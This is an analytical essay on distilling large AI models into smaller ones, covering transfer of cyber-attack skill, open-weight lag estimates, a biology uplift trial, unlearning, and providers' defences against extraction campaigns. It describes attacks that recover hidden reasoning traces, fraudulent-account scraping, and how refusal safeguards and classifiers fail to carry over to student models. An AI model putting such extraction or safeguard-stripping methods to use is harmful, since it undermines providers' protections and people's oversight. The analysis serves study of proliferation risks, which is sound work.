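A student model can get better at attacking software even if its teacher never demonstrates an attack, because learning to repair flaws involves learning what flaws look like. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes an internal study of this effect, in which researchers trained two versions of one pretrained student model on a teacher's programming and defensive security work. One version learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that users normally see. The other learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces, which OpenAI hides from users.

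According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the version trained on exact traces usually did better after this fine-tuning. After OpenAI trained both versions further, the exact-trace version stayed ahead only at the largest compute budget tested, and the other version did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the further training as reinforcement learning and describes the same result more loosely, saying that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets".

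A plausible explanation is that exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps only if the user pays for long reasoning. Reinforcement learning also lets the other student develop its own reasoning, so it depends less on the teacher's. If so, hiding the traces makes copying slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI is more optimistic and concludes that protecting the traces may limit the transfer of attack skills.

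OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion. It sells access to the teacher, it already hides the traces, and it accuses DeepSeek and people linked to Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, of trying to copy its models. The two news reports give the direction of the differences but no scores, so the advantage could be large or trivial.

The comparison also measures only what exact traces add. Both students learned from the teacher, so the difference between them doesn't show how much attack skill the ordinary answers passed on. That matters more for small models, because anyone with an account can collect ordinary answers. Measuring the effect of those answers would require a third model, trained for as long but without the teacher.

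### How far open models trail in cyber attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long cyberattack skills take to reach open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the delay at 4 to 7 months, shorter than the 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

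AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, from ones that suit a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a set of simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where a model has to carry out an entire attack by itself. The range AISI describes in most detail has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

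| Open-weight model | Short tasks | 32-step range |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

Both open models did relatively worse on the range. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

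These are large models. GLM-5.2's predecessor, GLM-5, has 744 billion parameters, and the smaller "Flash" version of DeepSeek V4 has 284 billion. The delay of 4 to 7 months is therefore the time until models with these attack skills can be downloaded, not until they can run on a laptop. AISI's comparison does not show how far a model with fewer than 40 billion parameters would get on the 32-step range. Small models' weaknesses on other long tasks suggest that it would fall further behind there than on the short tasks.

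An attacker may not need a small model, though. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token range run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for either version of Opus. Anyone who can rent suitable hardware can also run the open models privately, where no developer can monitor their use. A smaller model would mainly help someone who can't rent that hardware or who wants to run the model on an offline machine.

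The estimate may already be out of date for the hardest attacks. AISI warned that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, closed models that brought unusually large gains in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at offensive tasks. The article's full headline suggests distillation as a possible reason. Distillation could produce this gap if the student learned its teacher's common methods and missed the rare ones, but so could a smaller budget for computing or security training.

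### Small models on known flaws

The strongest claims for small models come from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it showcased several old flaws that the model had found. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, reports giving the relevant code to much smaller and cheaper models. All eight models in one test recognised a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, has about 20 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion for each token.

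The models did much worse at two harder tests. One used a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system, and Fort graded the models' analyses from A to F. The other used the repaired FreeBSD code, where the right answer is that the flaw has gone. Four of the models show how uneven the results were:

| Model | Parameters | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the repair | OpenBSD grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
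| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |

Size was a poor guide to performance, since the largest of these four models did worse than gpt-oss-120b on both harder tests. But neither model with fewer than 40 billion parameters gave a good analysis of the OpenBSD flaw. A model that also reports a flaw in the repaired code may have reported the original one without understanding it, just because it was asked to find one.

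Critics objected that AISLE had done the hardest part for the models. A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the original task to finding a needle in a haystack, and AISLE's version to telling a needle from a single straw. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, makes the same point and adds that the models received hints about what to look for. Fort accepts that his results are an upper bound on what the models would do when searching unaided, but argues that a well-designed search system can narrow down the code before a model examines it closely.

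False alarms make an unaided search much harder than the test suggests. Suppose a system has 35,000 files, 50 of them contain a serious flaw, and a model finds 80% of those flaws. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the files without a flaw, it produces 40 correct reports and about 1,750 wrong ones, so roughly one report in 45 is correct. The six models tested raised false alarms on the repaired code in 12 of 18 runs. At that false-alarm rate, only about one report in 580 would be correct.

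AISLE replied with a second experiment. In *System Over Model* (Fort, 2026), a simple program shows every file in a codebase to a cheap model, which then reviews its own findings several times. Asked to find the FreeBSD flaw in a 1,653-line file, gpt-oss-20b succeeded in two of three runs and Qwen3-32B in one. The repeated review also helped with the repaired code, which gpt-oss-20b now judged safe in all three runs.

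AISLE then scanned the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's range. Hundreds of findings remained after the model reviewed its own results, and many were wrong. Fort's team examined the 30 or 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. All the experiments that weekend, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model fees.

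This answers much of the objection about isolated code. But people, and probably larger models behind the coding assistants, still had to separate the real bugs from the rest. Fort also says this simple scanner would probably miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's full system has found. AISLE sells such a system, so it benefits if people believe the system around a model matters more than the model.

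Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. When Fort asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, several suggested approaches he found plausible, but none suggested the one Mythos had used, and AISLE didn't test whether any of them worked. The experiments are good evidence that models can recognise some serious flaws at a low running cost. They don't show that a small model can complete an attack, or that it learned from a larger model how to recognise flaws.

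### Knowledge and laboratory skill in biology

In biology, a person has to turn a model's advice into physical work. That work depends partly on rare specialist facts, which small models store badly unless a developer trains them in depth on one subject. It also depends on practical skill, which is harder to pass on because written instructions convey little of it, however good the model that writes them. For example, an experienced biologist can often tell by looking that a sample has gone wrong, and habitually avoids contaminating samples. Feedback is slow too, since an experiment may take days to fail.

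On written tests, models already outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing protocols and diagnosing laboratory problems, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners do laboratory work. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025.

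The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could use language models. That group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main question was how many people would complete the three central tasks.

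| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The models therefore gave no measurable help with the sequence as a whole, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the completion rate, about 10 people in their group would have finished instead of 5, and that difference could still be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

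Other results suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached each of 21 steps. That group also did better at growing cells, by a margin that narrowly missed statistical significance, and succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers planned an analysis of all the tasks together. They estimated that models raise success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

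The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because people learn manual work best by watching it. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for one central task. By the end, people who had used the models rated them less helpful than they had near the start, while people without them grew more convinced that they were missing something useful.

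The trial didn't include small models, but if frontier models added so little, a student model that had copied their biological knowledge would probably not have added more. It might also have made more of the factual errors that held people back. This reasoning applies only to models of that period and to beginners. Developers have since released much stronger models, and people have become better at using them. Someone with years of laboratory experience may lack only a few pieces of knowledge, which even a modest model could supply.

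### Removing the knowledge before training

A small model can't recall hazardous biology that it has never encountered. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dual-use biology (work with both beneficial and harmful applications) out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology, without any visible loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning the material through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after the original training failed far sooner.

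Models trained on filtered data could still use hazardous information if someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. Filtering would therefore be less useful for a small model that looks up most of its facts. It also can't affect base models that developers have already released without filtering.

Filtering seems much less promising for cyber attacks than for biology. Hazardous biology is a fairly distinct set of facts, so a developer can remove it and keep most other knowledge. Attack skills overlap with ordinary programming, and the concern behind OpenAI's study is that even harmless examples can teach them. Removing every example that might help an attacker would also make the model bad at writing and repairing software.

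### What a student inherits

OpenAI warns that a student can learn a teacher's capabilities without the safeguards that control their use. Some of those safeguards can't transfer because they aren't part of the model. A company may screen requests with a separate classifier, watch for suspicious accounts and ban users, but these measures don't carry over to a student running on someone else's computer.

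A teacher learns in training to refuse harmful requests, and a student could learn this too, but it needs examples of refusals in its training data. If a developer trains a student on a million of the teacher's solutions to harmless programming problems, the data gives the student no refusals to imitate. The student's response to a harmful request then depends mainly on its base model.

A test of political censorship supports this. The company CTGT trained versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) found that the DeepSeek teacher's censorship score was 45 points higher on questions sensitive to the Chinese government than on similar questions about other subjects. The students got better at finance but remained as uncensored as the original gpt-oss. CTGT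 has a commercial interest in this result because it sells such models to financial firms, and censorship is only an analogy for safety training. Still, the mechanism should be the same, since in both cases the teacher's behavior doesn't appear in the examples used to train the student.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Lee, Foote and colleagues, appears to conflict with this. Unlearning means training a model to lose a particular skill or piece of knowledge. Usually the model stops showing the skill, but the skill survives in its parameters and returns after a little more training. Lee and colleagues found that a new student trained on such a teacher's outputs lacks the skill and relearns it much less easily. Here, the restriction on the teacher seems to have passed to the student and become stronger.

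Both findings follow from the fact that a student learns only from its teacher's outputs:

| What the teacher has | Do the examples show it? | What happens in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Programming skill that also helps with attacks | Yes | It learns some of the skill |
| A habit of refusing harmful requests | Only if someone includes refusals | It usually doesn't learn the habit |
| A classifier that screens requests | No | It has no classifier |
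| A hidden skill that the teacher no longer shows | No | It doesn't learn the skill |

The result in the last row depends on the student starting from random parameters. Lee and colleagues also took a model that already had an unwanted skill and trained it to imitate a model that never had it. The two then behaved alike, but the student quickly regained the skill with further training. So a safe teacher can't remove a dangerous ability from a student whose base model already has it. Most small distilled models start from an existing base model, so this protection has to come from whoever trained the base model.

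Leaving dangerous subjects out of the training examples also isn't enough. Hinton and colleagues' student model learned to recognise the digit 3 without being shown any 3s. A student that receives a teacher's full probabilities might likewise pick up traces of an omitted subject, unless the teacher no longer shows the skill at all. Text alone carries less of this information than the probabilities.

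Distilling an unlearned teacher into a new student takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues proposed a version that needs less, which partly scrambles a copy of the unlearned model and trains that copy instead of a new student. At the strongest setting, retraining the resulting model in the removed skill was as hard as teaching it to a new model trained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60% to 80% as much compute as training that new model. Most of those experiments used simple language and arithmetic tasks, so the compute needed for a large general model is uncertain. A responsible developer might still accept the extra compute to make a safer small model, but someone who wants the dangerous skill has no reason to use either method.

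### From a test score to a completed attack

A harmful project has several stages, and its chance of success depends on all of them. If a beginner has a 55% chance of completing each of five stages, the chance of completing all five is 5%. A model that raises the chance at one stage to 69% raises the overall chance only to 6%, but one that helps equally at every stage raises it to 16%. A single weak stage can also limit the benefit of help with the others. If four stages have a 90% chance of success and the fifth has 8%, the project again succeeds about 5% of the time, and perfect help with the four easy stages would raise that only to 8%.

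Benchmarks mostly measure single stages of a project, usually ones that can be written as a question with a clear answer. In biology, the stages that a text model can help with least are also the slowest to repeat, so a student model can match its teacher's benchmark scores without making the whole project much easier. The limited benefit that Hong and colleagues found fits this pattern, even though their participants had access to some of the best models available at the time.

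The gap is likely to close sooner in cyber attacks, where every stage takes place on a computer and a model can often retry a failed step with little downside. But AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so repeated failures hurt a model less there than they would on a well-defended network. Small models need more attempts, so a well-defended network would hinder them more than it would large models.

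A direct test would give the 32-step network attack to three models with the same token limit: a large teacher, its small student, and a copy of the small model trained without the teacher. If the student scored well on short tasks but stalled at the same point in the attack as the model trained without the teacher, it would have learned the parts of an attack but not how to combine them.

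## Whether access to large teachers can be restricted

If small models can get some skills only from a capable teacher, the companies that own such teachers could slow the spread of those skills by restricting access to the teachers. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from American companies trying to stop Chinese developers from training on their models' outputs. The student models in these disputes are mostly large, but a defence that fails to stop their developers would probably also fail to stop someone training a small model on one subject, because that takes far fewer examples.

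### The reported campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. By Anthropic's account, the laboratories mostly sought Claude's abilities in programming, tool use and multi-step reasoning, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can replace a verifier when answers can't be checked automatically.

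In September, Anthropic published numbers more than ten times as large. Five Chinese firms collected over 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July, with a peak of nearly three million a day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies.

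If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as the examples DeepSeek made with R1, they would contain about 800 billion tokens. That is about 2% of the text used to train Qwen3, but nearly 190 times as much as DeepSeek used to tune its student models.

For dangerous capabilities, it matters which models the distillers reached. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one distillation case involved the company's Fable or Mythos-class models, which are its most capable. No case of any other kind of misuse in the report involved those models.

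In July, Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. A US official says in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at a July meeting. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to the US official.

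According to the same article, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found researchers using American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems, and companies building software to automate the work. The review confirms that distillation is common in China, but not the fraud or the size of the campaigns, for which the main evidence is Anthropic's own private records. Anthropic competes with these firms and lobbies for export controls on chips, so it benefits if people believe the firms depend on copying. Some Chinese models also identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but a model could learn that from chatbot text on ordinary web pages.

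### What the defences achieve

Anthropic and OpenAI have concentrated on hiding their models' reasoning traces, which are the most useful training data. They also use classifiers to spot extraction attempts, and ban accounts that seem to be working together.

Anthropic claimed in October that distillers now obtain 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens from Claude than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic measured this itself, without an independent audit, and only on its own platform. Distillers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic also admits that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new methods.

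Even a 99% cut can leave a lot of data. If a campaign of 151 million exchanges had obtained a reasoning trace every time, a 90% cut would leave 15 million traces and a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. The smaller number is still almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used for its students, and the s1 experiment needed only about 1,000.

According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, a student model's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain and partly on the compute available for training. Limiting outputs should therefore hinder a developer who wants to copy a frontier model's full range of skills much more than one who wants a single narrow skill and already has a good base model.

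OpenAI published figures of a different kind in November. It had six models attack its systems automatically, adapting to each response, and measured how often they recovered hidden reasoning:

| Reasoning targeted | Before the new safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

A success rate of 0.9% is low, but a distiller can try many times. OpenAI says a campaign in July made 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 accounts before the company stopped it. It hasn't said how many succeeded. At the success rates in the second row, the campaign would have collected about 3,700 traces before the change, which is more than enough for an experiment like s1, and about 140 after it, which probably isn't enough. So the improvement could make a real difference if OpenAI also catches campaigns early. Asianet Newsable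 reports that OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a typical week.

These are internal tests, though, and real attackers may find methods that OpenAI's six models didn't. Even when the traces are protected, any customer can still get the ordinary answers. In OpenAI's transfer study, the student without exact traces did better at the smaller compute budgets.

The restrictions also burden ordinary customers. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks, to make repeated attempts expensive. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that these charges can affect legitimate users too, and that several developers had to adapt their software to the new restrictions. Anthropic warns developers that one temporary workaround can make a model write many more tokens, which customers pay for.

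Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests. On a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day, that could still mean blocking up to 100,000 of them. Anthropic also loses money when it blocks distillers, because they pay for what they use. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, and the Hindustan Times article estimates that this may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue.

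### Making the outputs harder to learn from

Some companies want customers to see a model's reasoning. Antidistillation sampling, proposed in 2025, leaves the reasoning visible but changes which tokens the model picks, so that a student model trained on it learns less.

The provider keeps a small model, called a proxy, as a stand-in for the unknown student. For each possible next token x, it estimates how much worse the proxy would get at a set of test problems if it trained on that token. It then chooses tokens with probabilities proportional to

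exp(log p(x) / T + λΔ(x))

where p(x) is the teacher's usual probability for the token, T is the temperature, Δ(x) is the estimated harm to the proxy, and λ sets how much weight the harm gets. With λ at zero, the teacher writes normally.

Training the proxy separately on every possible token would take far too long. But for a small training step, the harm is proportional to

Δ(x) = ∇ℓ · ∇log p_proxy(x)

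Here ℓ is the proxy's loss on the test problems, and ∇ means the direction in parameter space in which a quantity rises fastest. Δ(x) is large if changing the proxy's parameters to make x more likely also raises its loss. The provider can estimate Δ(x) for the whole vocabulary at once by shifting the proxy's parameters slightly in the direction that raises ℓ and comparing each token's probability with and without the shift. This adds two passes through a small model for every token the teacher generates.

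The drawback is that customers get the altered text too. Suppose that at temperature 1 the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and that λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second. The teacher will then write the second token 64% of the time. If that token leads to a mistake, customers get the mistake as well. Raising λ harms students more but also makes the product worse.

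Tokens that harm the proxy may not harm the distiller's student, since the two models may differ. The distiller can also use a verifier to discard wrong solutions, or have another model rewrite the traces. Simpler defences, such as planting errors in some responses or cutting them short, involve the same trade-off. A provider could apply them only to suspicious accounts, but their success would then depend on identifying the distillers.

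### How far distillation speeds up Chinese developers

The value of these defences depends on how much distillers would lose without access. Researchers put Chinese models about three to six months behind the best American ones, according to the Hindustan Times article. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates in the same article that the gap could almost double without distillation, which would mean that distillation saves Chinese developers somewhat less than three to six months.

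Distillation probably saves more compute than it used to. American companies now spend over half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from 5% in early 2024, and a student model can skip much of the search for solutions that these methods involve. R1's students had less to skip, because reasoning training took at most 13% of R1's total compute.

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is more doubtful. She has testified that distillation's role is unclear and that other factors matter at least as much. Chinese developers have other strengths. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at a leading conference, and AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese laboratories with leading the world in research on making models more efficient. The same essay cites a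 former ByteDance researcher who said that some laboratories, short of chips and good data, distilled from Claude "just to be fast" instead of building their own training systems.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the benefits of distillation vary widely. A laboratory that hasn't built a full training process for a skill can improve greatly by copying the best model at it. But he thinks most distillation is routine work, such as cleaning up and rewriting existing data, which many companies' models can do. If he is right, cutting off one provider would hardly affect the routine work and would mainly slow a laboratory down on skills it hasn't yet learned to train for itself.

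Events in late 2026 offer a rough test of the new defences. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate, in line with Khan's figure, that the lag could grow to nine months if the defences hold back Chinese models. But the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at around the same time, and Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to chips. American companies also released stronger models. A wider gap would therefore not show that the defences had caused it.

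All of this concerns how long a large national industry needs to catch up. Nobody has made a similar estimate for small models, which may depend more on teachers. A group that can only afford to tune a 4-billion-parameter model can't replace the teacher's search with its own, whereas ByteDance can spend billions of dollars on its own reinforcement learning.

### Teachers that anyone can download

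A small group doesn't need access to Claude or GPT-6.2 if an open-weight model already has the skill it wants to teach a smaller model. The group can use the open-weight model as the teacher without facing account bans or classifiers. The developer can't recall the model or the traces that people have saved.

GLM-5.3 shows how a skill could spread this way. Anthropic says that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) tried to distil capabilities from Claude while developing the model, and that a US government centre judged it the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber attacks, able to build complete exploits. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. If GLM-5.3 learned some of this skill from Claude, anyone who distils GLM-5.3 can now get part of Claude's skill without contacting Anthropic. If it didn't, Zhipu has shown that a developer can reach that level without Claude.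 Either way, blocking access to Claude no longer keeps that level of skill from other developers.

Restricting closed teachers therefore delays copying only until a capable open-weight model appears. For attack skills, AISI put that delay at 4 to 7 months, though perhaps longer for the strongest models. The defences of closed models partly determine its length. Once an open model reaches the same level, only its developer could have limited copying, through choices made before release such as filtering the training data or not publishing the parameters.

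### Incentives and law

*Countering Model Distillation* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives that make distillation attractive, even if they greatly raise its cost or make the resulting models worse. In a hypothetical case where a laboratory could develop a skill for $100 million or copy it for $1 million, a defence that made copying ten times as expensive would still leave it at a tenth of the cost of development. The defence would have to raise the cost of copying more than a hundredfold before the laboratory would save money by doing its own research. A student that is only 80% as good as its teacher may also be well worth having if the alternative is to wait six months.

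RAND concludes that broader policy tools might be needed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and trade blacklisting "will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft. Anthropic wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal and treat it as seriously as breaches of chip export controls.

Existing law gives companies limited help against distillation. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers a trade-secret claim very unlikely to succeed on the facts as the companies describe them. Distillation often breaks a company's terms of service, but so do many trivial things. LawAI sees more promise in a claim under American computer fraud law, which could apply when someone uses false identities to get around access limits. That claim would not cover a customer who openly buys answers or a developer who downloads an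 open-weight teacher.

Stopping distillation would also leave other ways to catch up. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says China could get more computing power by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or making them at home. It also lists industrial espionage. Distilling from a stolen copy of a closed model would work better than training on any number of its answers.

### How compute thresholds treat a distilled model

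Several laws identify powerful models by the compute used to train them. A distilled model can be far more capable than one would expect from its own training compute, so it matters how these laws count the teacher's compute.

Suppose a developer tunes Qwen3-8B-Base with three passes through DeepSeek's 805,000 examples. Training the base model took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the tuning takes about 6 × 10²⁰. Generating the examples with R1, including those DeepSeek discarded, took at most 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, so counting that compute barely changes the total. Counting all of R1's training as well would raise the total to about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

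| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Whole student | Tuning run alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Above | Below |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Below | Below |
| California and New York, frontier model | 10²⁶ | Below | Below |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence, monitoring | 10²² | Above | Below |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence, ban | 10²⁴ | Above | Below |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to counting distillation. It counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, along with general training and fine-tuning. This includes the compute a teacher uses to write examples, but the Act doesn't list the teacher's own training. R1 would have to write about 110 trillion tokens to bring this student up to the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the EU did count the teacher's training, a student of R1 would still be below the threshold, but a student of any model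 trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would be above it, however little it had learned.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also cover developers who modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Alibaba's base model, that threshold would be about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the tuning run uses a thousandth of that. Alibaba would have duties as the base model's provider, but the developer who distilled R1 into it would not.

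California's SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the original model's total, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large project into parts. Even so, the student's total training compute is only about one-sixtieth of the threshold.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model, as well as frontier models themselves, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Even the original clause would not have covered the example, because R1 is too small to count as a frontier model and the tuning would cost under $1,000. The clause was aimed at companies that distil their own largest models into commercial products, where compute can easily cost millions.

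Of these proposals, only the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would stop a developer from training the 8-billion-parameter base model. Its compute limits would not cover the tuning run, although its separate restrictions on research might. So even the strictest proposal would limit new base models much more than it would limit what people do with models they have already downloaded.

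Lowering the thresholds wouldn't fix this. A limit of 10²⁰ FLOP would catch the tuning run, but one high-end AI chip working at 40% of full speed reaches that limit in about three days, so regulators would have to monitor a huge number of harmless projects.

### Buying time

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report published in August, puts these problems into economic terms. It starts from the observation that a capability gets cheaper to reproduce once somebody has demonstrated it. In its framework, each actor compares what the capability is worth to it with what it costs to acquire, so more actors want the capability as the cost falls. The authorities are willing to let only some of them have it and must hold back a growing number of others. If that number becomes more than they can keep holding back, control fails even though the policy hasn't changed.

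In Sytsma's framework, failure requires three conditions to hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Measures that raise the cost of acquisition, such as export controls, deter actors who were only just willing to pay. These measures only delay acquisition, because the cost keeps falling. Enforcement methods that don't become much more expensive as the number of actors grows can extend the delay.

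How much time a cost increase buys is easy to estimate if the cost falls at a steady rate. If a control multiplies the cost by m, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, it takes

ln m / ln r

years for the cost to return to where it started. Making a capability ten times as expensive buys about 15 months if its cost falls by a factor of 6 a year, and a little over three years if it falls by a factor of 2. Those are roughly the limits of the plausible range for developers working without a teacher. An open-weight release can end the delay at once, because the cost then drops to that of a download.

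Sytsma recommends using the delay to protect the other inputs someone needs to turn a capability into harm, since these may stay scarce after the models are widely available. In biology, they include materials, equipment and people with practical laboratory skills, and a small model on a laptop supplies none of them. Cyber attacks need fewer scarce inputs, but an attacker still needs an unpatched flaw. During the delay, defenders can use the strongest models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good.
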